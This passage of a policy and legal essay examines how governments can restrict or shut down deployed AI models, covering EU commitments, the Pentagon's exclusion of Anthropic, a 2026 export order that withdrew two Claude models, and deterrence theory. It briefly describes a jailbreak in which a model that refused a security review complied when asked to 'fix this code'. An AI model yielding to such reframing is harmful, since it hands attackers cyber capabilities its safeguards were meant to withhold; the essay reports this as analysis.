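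Even so, the declaration probably does not rule out recall permanently. It covers the risk that the commitments address, so it would not apply to a different danger. The Commission can also evaluate the model again and argue that defeated filters are a new situation. EU authorities can generally replace a decision for the future when circumstances change, though they have to respect expectations that their own assurances created. A provider that breached its commitments would have a weaker claim to those expectations. Recall would be harder to justify if the provider did everything it promised and the risk remained, because the Commission would have to explain why measures it had accepted as sufficient no longer were. That argument would take time, and the model might remain in use meanwhile. The Commission could avoid much of this difficulty by giving each acceptance an expiry date and stating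 the conditions for reopening it.

No enforcement practice yet settles these questions. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and by late November the Commission did not appear to have published any request or accepted any commitments under Article 93.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

American courts, by contrast, have ruled on a duty to consider milder measures in a dispute involving an AI company, separate from the lawsuit over the June 2026 order against foreign users. The dispute began when the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 the department labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and excluded it from defence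 work.

The department used two statutes, both of which require a written finding that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available" to reduce the risk. One of them, section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, also requires the department to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures it considered and why they would not work. Anthropic challenged the use of each statute in a different court, with different results.

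The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) suspended the section 3252 designation in March, partly because the department had disregarded safeguards such as the duty to consider less intrusive measures. In the final ruling on 27 August, the court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found that the department had repeated the statutory phrase about less intrusive measures without discussing any such measures. The six notices to Congress were identical and didn't discuss any either. Lin inferred that the department had stated the conclusion without doing the reasoning.

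The department had obvious alternatives to consider. It could have used its ordinary purchasing powers to remove Claude, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. When the government argued that those powers would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor, Lin replied that the department had not raised this concern when it made the decision, and that ordinary rules on subcontractors seemed to cover it. The department had also given no evidence of urgency that would excuse it from hearing the company first. Because the department controlled when it would deploy any new version of Claude, concern about future versions did not justify immediate action.

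Lin also held that the label was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that the company did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". Because Lin found several defects, the ruling does not show that a poorly reasoned finding on milder measures would by itself have defeated an otherwise sound exclusion.

A month later, on 25 September, the government won under the other statute, section 4713 of title 41, which refers to risks from "any person". In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Anthropic had argued that the label branded it a threat to national security and so harmed it more than an ordinary termination would have. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority thought ending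 the contracts for the same stated reasons would have been just as stigmatising, and noted that the company's valuation had since reportedly passed $900 billion. The majority also accepted the department's preference for a "clean break" over reviewing Claude's uses system by system, which would have brought delay, expense and uncertainty. The department allowed up to 180 days for removing Claude.

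Judge Henderson dissented, mainly over the definition of supply chain risk. She thought Congress was concerned with threats such as foreign sabotage. She objected that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

Neither court required the department to have tried a milder measure. They differed in how much explanation they expected and how far they trusted the department's judgement. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the exclusion while the case proceeded, it contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States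 Department of War*.

Both decisions stand for now. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* describes a permanent injunction against the section 3252 designation, while the section 4713 exclusion remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed several panels that sided with the executive.

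The dispute is an imperfect guide to a safety shutdown. The department was a customer choosing its suppliers, and it objected that the model did too little rather than too much. Everyone else could still use Claude. A regulator that closed a model to the whole public would impose a heavier burden and could not rely on a buyer's freedom to choose its suppliers.

### Can a challenger use each new rung against shutdown?

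The cases give the opponents' objection some support. In *Playboy*, the milder alternative that defeated the severe rule was in the same Act. In *State Farm*, the agency had to consider requiring airbags alone because airbags were already part of its standard. A regulator that publishes a ladder of restrictions will therefore find it harder to claim that it never thought of the milder ones. It also has more to explain, because a challenger can propose combinations of them. The four categories of deployment correction short of shutdown can be used alone or together in fifteen ways, before counting different cap sizes or lists of approved users.

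The reply is that an alternative counts under the European condition of necessity only if it is equally effective. In the numerical example from the threshold model, the restriction prevents 60 per cent of the harm and shutdown prevents all of it. If the authority's aim is to prevent the harm, the restriction does not qualify as an alternative, however light its burden. Ten more restrictions that each prevent 60 per cent would not change this unless some combination of them prevented nearly all of the harm.

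This reply is strong against the general objection, but it depends on how the authority describes its aim. If the aim is to reduce the risk to a tolerable level, a restriction that reaches that level is as effective as shutdown for legal purposes. The two supply-chain statutes pose a bigger problem because they refer to milder measures available "to reduce" the risk. Under a literal reading, a measure that reduced the risk slightly could block an exclusion. The D.C. Circuit did not apply the phrase that way when it accepted the clean break, but a drafter who wants to keep shutdown available would do better to refer to measures that reduce the risk to the same extent.

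The condition that disadvantages must not be disproportionate also revives part of the objection. At a 15 per cent probability of harm, moving from restriction to shutdown in the same example adds more disruption than it prevents in expected harm. A challenger could concede that the restriction is less effective and still argue that the additional protection does not justify the additional disruption. At 30 per cent, the protection outweighs the disruption and the argument fails. Judges rarely have figures like these, and *Fedesa* suggests that they will tolerate heavy losses for an important aim. But where the argument succeeds, the court is objecting to the same trade-off that makes shutdown the worse choice in the model.

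Uncertainty about whether a lesser restriction would work is a greater danger to a justified shutdown. The people responsible for a model may not know whether a new filter will stop 60 per cent of the harm or 99 per cent. Under strict scrutiny, that uncertainty counts against the government, as it did in *Playboy*, and an untested restriction can look plausible because nobody has seen it fail. Under more deferential tests, a reasoned prediction is usually enough. Each new intermediate restriction therefore adds most to the authority's legal burden where judges demand proof. The authority can reduce that burden by testing its restrictions before an emergency and recording how they fail.

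If a regulator loses on this point, a dangerous model does not necessarily return to service at once. American judges can send a flawed decision back to the agency while leaving it in force. They weigh the seriousness of the error against the disruption of cancelling the decision. Lin declined to do this in Anthropic's case because she had found errors of substance and no evidence that cancellation would endanger national security. She contrasted the case with designations that the D.C. Circuit had left in force while the agency corrected purely procedural errors. A regulator with strong evidence of danger but a thin discussion of milder measures could reasonably argue that its decision should also stay in force while it corrects the error.

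## The June 2026 order that became a worldwide shutdown

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's two most capable models. It was the U.S. government's first order limiting access to a deployed AI model. Anthropic then withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans, so a graduated restriction became a full shutdown. The order ended before any judge could rule on it.

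### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work.

That week researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got round its safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak and said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading model. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning,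 according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Relations were already poor. Besides the dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic had told officials that it had added about 50 organisations to the 111 they had approved to receive an earlier Mythos model. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, write that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

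An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time in which the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m., three days after Fable 5's public release.

The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence, "until further notice", before any foreign national anywhere in the world could have access to either model, according to Bloomberg journalists who saw a copy (News Times, 2026). It did not order a general shutdown. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

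### Why an order against foreigners closed the models to everyone

American export control law contains a "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. An order based on this rule therefore restricts access by nationality as well as location. Anthropic was already keeping its models from foreign adversaries, but it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Because the order took effect at once, the company concluded that it could comply only by closing the models to everyone.

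Blocking a class of users is one of the milder deployment corrections, but a developer can use it only if the controls are in place before the order comes. To limit a model by nationality, a developer has to collect and check evidence of each user's citizenship and connect the result to the system that admits requests. After the episode, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed such controls.

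Checking the nationality of account holders would not have been enough, because an American business may have foreign employees using its account. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that controls on a model's weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault.

### How the models came back

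Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but talks ended on Tuesday 16 June without agreement. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible at present, but the later settlement required less than that.

On 26 June, Lutnick wrote in a letter that "appropriate safeguards" allowed trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again (quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Organisations named in an annex no longer needed a licence for themselves or their foreign employees. The State of AI, citing Reuters, reports that the annex named more than 100 organisations and that Anthropic's own non-citizen staff also regained access.

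The new terms depended on a user's organisation, not their nationality. Anthropic could enforce them because it had always supplied Mythos 5 to selected partners. This probably helps explain why Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, while the model with the reported jailbreak stayed offline.

The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic reports that in over 99 per cent of cases the classifier blocks the technique Amazon found, and that an older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The 99 per cent figure covers only one known technique, so it does not indicate how well Fable 5 resists others.

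Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Mythos 5 stayed limited to the approved American organisations while the company negotiated wider access.

Sources give different lengths for the shutdown because they count to different days. The controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) uses that figure, but also gives 30 June as the day Fable 5 returned. Fable 5 actually returned on 1 July, 19 days after the controls began, and *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado) uses that figure.

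### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The administration's case comes mainly from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House. Tom's Hardware reports that Sacks wrote on 13 June that a partner trusted by both sides had shown how to get past Fable 5's safeguards. He claimed that the government had warned Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Sacks said the administration then acted "reluctantly" and would lift the restriction once Anthropic patched the jailbreak. Rozenshtein quotes him describing the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Another source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

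Anthropic disputes both the danger and the process. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the day of the order, the company wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, and had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company had never claimed its safeguards were perfect. It had tested them for thousands of hours with the U.S. government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

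Anthropic later acknowledged in a post that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But every other model the company tried on that task could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Three less capable models, among them OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities.

The security specialist Katie Moussouris read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. According to CEPA, a think tank, the researchers took open-source code with known flaws, added code in which they had planted flaws, and asked Fable 5 for a security review. The model refused, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code" instead. Moussouris's opinion carries weight because she saw the evidence, although Anthropic chose to show it to her.

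The two accounts of the negotiations may be closer than Krikorian suggests in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, which argues that they cannot both be true. In both, officials demanded action before the letter and Anthropic left the models online. Anthropic's representatives responded to the pressure by arguing that the flaw was trivial, and an official who thought it grave could easily have taken that as a refusal to fix it. The accounts still conflict over whether Anthropic had a real chance to repair the flaw. Herrera and Nolan report a demand to fix the jailbreak or remove the models, while Anthropic's source told Axios only of a demand to remove them. The difference may have mattered little, since Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

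The two sides were partly assessing different dangers. Anthropic compared what the jailbroken Fable 5 had produced with what other models can produce. Officials told Axios that they did not regard other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. That concerns the ability behind the safeguards, which a better jailbreak might release. This risk could exist even if Anthropic's comparison is entirely accurate, but it does not show that Amazon's technique came close to releasing the full ability. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

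The available record neither confirms nor refutes Sacks's denial that the Pentagon dispute was the motive. In the days after the order, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* observed that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Maldonado notes that the settlement, reached through private letters, also produced no public standard for what had triggered the action or satisfied the government.

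### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion is an American company based in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a temporary block in the meantime.

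Legion claimed that no statute authorised the order. Rasser describes two of its arguments. One was that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a possible basis for the order, excludes informational materials. The other relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance.

Legal opinion on the order was divided. Rozenshtein thought it had at least a plausible basis in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement immediately by writing to a single company, and it had already done so to block sales of advanced chips to China. It is less clear that using a model remotely counts as an export, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls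 to remote access, which suggests its members doubted that existing law covered it. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

No court decided the question. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped its claims after the government rescinded the order. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, still objected that an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (quoted in Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

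Legion sued on the eleventh day and the order ended a week later, so the episode doesn't show whether a milder order would have fared better in court. A shutdown can escape judicial review if it ends quickly, unless a statute provides for a quick hearing, as the mining law in *Hodel* did.

### The case that middle options were missing

Anthropic objected on the first day that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a model available to hundreds of millions of people. More than 80 security leaders, led by Alex Stamos, called the shutdown reckless because it took tools away from defenders while comparable abilities remained available elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had been evaluating the models, lost access to them. According to Maldonado, British lawmakers noted that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 at the time of the shutdown.

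Rasser attributes these losses to the government's lack of intermediate measures. With options such as required patches, closer monitoring or narrower access, he argues, it would have had choices between doing nothing and switching off two models worldwide. Maldonado treats the settlement as proof that narrower options existed, since Mythos 5 came back for roughly 100 vetted institutions.

That proof is fairly good for Mythos 5. Officials had approved a list of customers for its predecessor only weeks earlier, so they could have limited Mythos 5 to a list on 12 June, though they would first have had to agree on that list with Anthropic. The proof is much weaker for Fable 5, which went straight from complete withdrawal to general release. Its return depended on a classifier that Anthropic had not yet trained when the order came.

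Maldonado would have preferred the procedure that software companies use for security flaws. The government would tell the company about the problem in confidence, the company would get a fixed period to repair it, and regulators would escalate only if the repair failed. Sacks could answer that the government did ask for a repair first. If he is right, the government tried the mildest step first, but it had no realistic deadline and no agreed way to decide how serious the flaw was. Adding more kinds of restriction would not have fixed either problem.

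The value of a middle option also depends on which account of the danger is correct. If other models could already do everything the jailbreak unlocked, even the full shutdown prevented almost no harm, and an ordinary patch would have been enough. If the jailbreak gave attackers a usable weapon, shutting down the model until Anthropic had fixed it may have been reasonable. A middle option is most useful if the danger was somewhere in between.

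On 12 June, however, officials did not have a settled answer, and may have thought a temporary shutdown prudent for that reason. There is a stronger case for pausing to wait for better evidence if the harm would be permanent. This pause did produce evidence, since the review led both Anthropic and the government to run tests. But it was only partly reversible, because Anthropic could restore access but not the lost work or customers' confidence.

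### Acting within a day without a ladder

The opposite reading is based on the speed of the shutdown. Both models were withdrawn about a day after Jassy's conversation with Bessent and less than five hours after the letter. The government had no statute written for dangerous AI models and no published trigger for intervening. Ten days before the letter, an executive order had set up voluntary review and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. The government acted without the hesitation that supporters of graduated restrictions expect from an authority in this position.

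The shutdown was fast for reasons specific to this case. The Commerce Department could use a type of letter that needs no public consultation. Anthropic hosted the models, so it could withdraw them in an evening, and it chose to obey and negotiate.

The officials may also have had an unusually low threshold for acting. In the threshold model, an authority that cares little about losses to a company it distrusts, or to that company's customers, will order a shutdown on weak evidence. Such an authority would have acted quickly whether or not the danger was real. A less hostile administration, or one that depended more on the company, might have behaved as supporters predict. A single intervention is also no evidence of how often officials learn of a dangerous model and leave it alone.

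### Whether a second shutdown has become less likely

The damage from the first shutdown might discourage another. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that lifting the order did not restore trust among users abroad. They note that a day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download and advertised access without borders, which they regard as a response to the order. A model takes far longer than a day to prepare, so the order more likely affected the marketing than the release. Rozenshtein thought the government itself wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry.

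Other consequences make it easier to intervene again. Maldonado expects careful customers to arrange backups and divide their work among several suppliers, which would reduce their losses in another shutdown. Developers that learn to check nationality could carry out a similar order without closing a model to everyone. Officials also have reason to think the order worked, since Anthropic changed its safeguards and made commitments within three weeks. No court has ruled that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

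OpenAI's subsequent release of GPT-5.6 is the best available evidence. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 regained its first users, OpenAI released the model only to a short list of government-approved partners. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the administration extended its restrictions to a second company, whereas CEPA says OpenAI limited its own release because of White House concerns. In both accounts, a milder measure came before general release, and nobody had to withdraw a model that customers were already using.

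A person familiar with the order had predicted as much to Axios, calling it a "de-facto licensing regime" that companies would not dare to defy. If that is right, shutdowns may become rarer because developers ask for permission first, even if officials remain as willing to order them. An unnamed administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government before release. That statement of intent concerns new models, so it does not show what the government would do about a dangerous model that customers had relied on for a year instead of three days.

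## Whether a ladder makes the threat of intervention believable

A developer whose model has run inside banks and hospitals for a year may doubt that any government would shut it down, because the government would have to answer for the disruption. Supporters of graduated restrictions think milder measures solve this problem, because an authority can impose them without causing much disruption. The argument comes from military strategy, where people have disputed it since the 1950s, and scholars of regulation later adapted it to companies.

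### A threat too large to believe

In January 1954 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that the United States would deter aggression mainly through its capacity for massive retaliation. This was cheaper than keeping large armies near every possible battlefield. Critics such as the political scientist William Kaufmann replied that Soviet leaders would not believe the United States would risk its own cities over a minor attack. In *The Uncertain Trumpet* (1960), General Maxwell Taylor, a former Army chief of staff, proposed a "flexible response", with forces that could meet an attack at whatever level it came. The Kennedy administration took up the idea in 1961, and NATO adopted it in 1967.

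The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a threat's credibility may depend on how much carrying it out would hurt the party making it. A threat of atomic destruction would work well enough against a small misdemeanour, unless the person threatened found it too awful to be real. An all-out threat also gives an opponent who decides to defy it strong reason to start with an all-out attack, since a smaller one would bring the same punishment.

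But Schelling also saw a drawback to milder options. Readiness to fight a limited war may weaken the threat of massive retaliation, because it gives the threatening side a lesser evil to choose. The option of a rate limit could weaken the threat of shutdown in the same way, by leading the opponent to expect the milder measure to displace the harsher one.

### What a lower rung contributes

The threatening side can demonstrate a small threat by carrying it out. In Schelling's example of foreign aid, the recipient may not believe a donor that threatens to end all aid over any misuse of funds, because the break would hurt both governments. If the donor instead threatens to cut aid slightly for each small misuse, the recipient can believe the threat or learn from the first few cuts that it is real. A regulator could likewise tighten a cap on a model's users each time the developer missed a deadline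 for repairs. The method requires a series of small violations, so it would do little about a model that could cause a catastrophe with a single answer.

Schelling's better-known idea is the "threat that leaves something to chance". Suppose one of two people in a rowing boat threatens to overturn it and drown them both unless the other rows. The other won't believe the threat. But if the first starts rocking the boat, the danger becomes real, because neither can be sure it will stay upright. Schelling thought limited war deterred partly in this way. Besides inflicting direct losses, it raises the risk of a general war that neither side wants or fully controls.

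A threat to risk all-out war is easier to carry out than a threat to start one. If a country threatens certain all-out war and its opponent goes ahead anyway, it must either start the war or lose its credibility. If it threatens a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war, it can carry out the threat and still have a 95% chance of avoiding that war. A lower rung can therefore get some of its deterrent effect from the risk of reaching the highest one, without anyone having to decide to use the highest one.

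This second mechanism fits AI regulation poorly. Nothing forces a regulator to move from a rate limit to a shutdown, and courts would be unlikely to accept a shutdown decided by lottery. The nearest equivalent is an automatic trigger, which takes the final decision away from officials who might hesitate. Schelling wanted threats to leave as little room for discretion as possible. If the limits are vague, both sides will have an interest in concluding that nobody crossed them.

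Schelling's distinction between deterring and compelling is more useful here. Deterring someone means keeping them from starting something, while compelling them means making them act, often by threatening a punishment that continues until they comply. Schelling noted that landlords remove tenants more easily by shutting off the utilities than by threatening eviction. Restricting a faulty model until its developer repairs it works the same way, because the developer loses revenue every day without the regulator having to make another decision.

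Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, worked out the steps in far more detail. His 1965 ladder had 44 rungs and six thresholds. The Harvard Crimson's review *On War and Violence* (1965) describes it as running from an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, to "spasm war", in which a nation fires its entire arsenal. Prospect's *Imagining Armageddon* traces the ladder to the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, which suggested that leaders could manage a nuclear confrontation step by step. Kahn had earlier written as though escalation would probably be uncontrollable.

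Kahn saw a rung mainly as a place to stop and decide. The publisher's summary of his *On Escalation* describes leaders choosing among numerous options at each rung before escalation continues. A passage collected on Edward Betts's website reports his view that two powers would rarely climb methodically and might skip rungs. Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder* reproduces another image he suggested, a department store lift that stops at seven floors, each offering several options of varying intensity. The categories of deployment correction resemble the store more than the ladder. Kahn's work does not support the claim that a developer must try each restriction in turn.

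### The gradual bombing of North Vietnam

If retaliation comes only in "the large economy size", as Schelling put it, an opponent can advance in small steps, none of which seems to justify it. A ladder helps against this tactic by allowing a small response to each small encroachment. But it also lets the opponent learn what response each encroachment will bring, stay just below the next trigger, and use the time between steps to prepare.

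The United States tried gradual pressure on a large scale in Vietnam. In late 1964 President Johnson's advisers compared a "fast/full squeeze" of heavy bombing with a "progressive squeeze-and-talk", in which bombing would increase slowly alongside offers to negotiate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to strike hard from the start. Johnson chose gradual escalation, partly because he feared drawing China into the war. The campaign, Operation Rolling Thunder, began in March 1965 in the southern part of North Vietnam and moved towards Hanoi, pausing several times to invite talks. When it ended in the autumn of 1968, North Vietnam was still fighting in the South.

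Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, who had commanded American forces in the Pacific, blamed gradualism in *Strategy for Defeat* (1978). The gradual approach did give North Vietnam time to prepare. American aircraft spotted anti-aircraft missile sites under construction in spring 1965, but Washington did not let pilots attack any until a missile shot down an American plane that July. By the time bombers struck the main oil depots in June 1966, the North Vietnamese had spread much of their fuel around the country in drums and small tanks.

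The political scientist Robert Pape argued in *Bombing to Win* (1996) that a faster campaign would also have failed. Until 1968, communist forces in the South fought mainly as guerrillas and needed few supplies from the North. The historian Mark Clodfelter, in *The Limits of Air Power* (1989), estimated that they needed about 34 tons of outside supplies a day, which a handful of lorries could carry. Defenders of heavy bombing point to the intense raids of 1972, which came shortly before the peace agreement of January 1973. Pape replies that North Vietnam had by then switched to conventional warfare, which was more vulnerable to bombing because it used far more fuel and ammunition. Washington was also demanding less, since it no longer insisted that North Vietnamese troops leave the South.

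There is good evidence that gradualism helped North Vietnam adapt, but much weaker evidence that it decided the outcome. On Pape's account, the bombing failed because North Vietnam could bear the losses and cared more about winning, and reaching the same level of bombing sooner would not have changed that. Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* makes a broader criticism of the theory of bargaining by force, using the Prussian theorist Clausewitz to object to models of war that neglect chance, fear and passion. A developer is easier to understand than a nation at war, but there is still the question of how much it can bear. A company with large reserves may outlast a mild restriction, and meanwhile it can lobby, prepare a lawsuit or move customers to another model.

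### The enforcement pyramid

Regulators whose only power is a drastic one have the same problem as Dulles. If an agency can punish a television station only by taking it off the air, doing so will be politically impossible except for the most extraordinary offences, so the agency's warnings are not very credible. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, cite Schelling on this point and compare such an agency to a country that has nuclear weapons but no conventional forces. They see the same effect in criminal justice, where police decline to arrest drunk drivers if the law makes imprisonment mandatory.

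Their remedy is an enforcement pyramid. The regulator starts by trying to persuade the company to comply, and moves up only if the company refuses. In their example, the steps after persuasion are a warning letter, civil fines, criminal prosecution, temporary suspension of the licence or closure of the plant, and permanent loss of the licence. The width of each layer shows how often the regulator should use that measure, and persuasion, at the base, should resolve most cases. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

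The pyramid also discourages delay. Companies save money, and may win concessions, by postponing compliance while they negotiate. They gain less from this if each refusal brings a heavier penalty and more frequent inspections. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that having many possible sanctions also makes a regulator's threats harder to discount, because it is expensive for a company to work out how likely each one is, and that this leaves the regulator room to bluff.

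Parker (2021), in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, gives two reasons why the order of the steps matters. Calculating companies will comply early to avoid what comes next, and companies that comply out of duty will accept a harsh penalty more readily if the regulator tried dialogue first. The second reason has no counterpart in Kahn or in massive retaliation, but it resembles the legal advantage that Justice Gorsuch saw, in the TikTok case, in having tried a milder measure first.

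All this depends on the severe sanctions at the top of the pyramid. Ayres and Braithwaite say that if these disappear, persuasion becomes less likely to work. They predict that the more severe the highest sanction is, the more cases the regulator will settle at the base. Their evidence is a study of 96 Australian agencies, which found a group of "benign big guns" that held enormous powers and almost never used them. Australia's central bank could take over banks, and its broadcasting tribunal could revoke licences, yet both relied on quiet pressure. But the study did not measure how well the agencies achieved their aims, so it does not show whether those that rarely used their powers had frightened everyone into complying or were simply lenient.

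The pyramid's mild measures are supposed to work because the authority can credibly threaten a severe one, so anyone who cites the pyramid in favour of graduated restrictions has to accept that condition. Whether an authority can keep an unused shutdown power in working order is a separate problem.

### Tests of the pyramid

Scholars have rarely tested the theory of responsive regulation as a whole. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) asked companies how the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission had behaved, and how they had responded, over the course of an investigation. In 2004 and 2005, 999 large Australian businesses answered the survey, though only those with experience of an investigation could have described one.

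Nielsen and Parker tested two versions of the theory. In the "tit for tat" version, the regulator responds to resistance with toughness and to cooperation with leniency. The "restorative justice" version puts more weight on dialogue and repairing the harm. They found little evidence that tit-for-tat enforcement was happening. Where it did happen, they found a little evidence that it changed companies' behaviour, but none that it changed their attitudes. For restorative treatment, they found clearer evidence of an effect on attitudes, but none of an effect on behaviour.

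The result weakly supports the claim that escalation changes conduct. It is stronger evidence that regulators may not escalate in practice, even where the law gives them a full range of sanctions. However, the companies were describing their own cases and may have seen a response as harsh or arbitrary when officials thought it measured. *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority* (Mascini and Van Wijk, 2009) found this kind of misunderstanding. Inspectors handled similar cases in different styles, and companies tended to perceive more coercion than the inspectors intended. A company that misreads a sanction in this way will struggle to learn what the next step will be.

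*The Fels Effect* (Parker and Nielsen 2011) uses the same Australian survey and finds more support for the theory. Companies that saw the Commission as a strong deterrent threat managed compliance somewhat better. Those that saw it as both strong and fair had better attitudes as well as better compliance management. Only a minority saw it as both, and a company's own resources and management style probably mattered more than its opinion of the Commission. Companies that already took compliance seriously may also have been more likely to think the Commission fair.

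The wider evidence on responsive regulation is unsettled. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020), which introduced a review of the international literature, acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether the approach outperforms the alternatives on average, or where it works best. John Braithwaite's website lists studies as evidence that it is effective, including a 2016 systematic review of research on deterring corporate crime. Severe sanctions can also backfire. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* cites research in which nonviolent resistance to regimes succeeded twice as often as armed struggle, and concludes that the "benign big gun" cannot be a general theory of social action. That finding concerns violence, so it is weak evidence about a regulator that can revoke licences.

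None of these studies compares a regulator that has only a drastic power with an otherwise similar one that also has milder measures. That comparison would come closest to testing whether graduated restrictions make intervention more credible.

### A likely small sanction against an unlikely large one

A milder sanction can deter more than a harsher one if the authority applies it often enough. If a sanction would cost a developer 100 but the authority applies it in only 2 per cent of the cases that call for it, its expected cost is 2. A sanction of 10 that the authority applies in 60 per cent of cases has an expected cost of 6. A developer that saves 5 by leaving a fault unrepaired would therefore repair it only under the milder policy.

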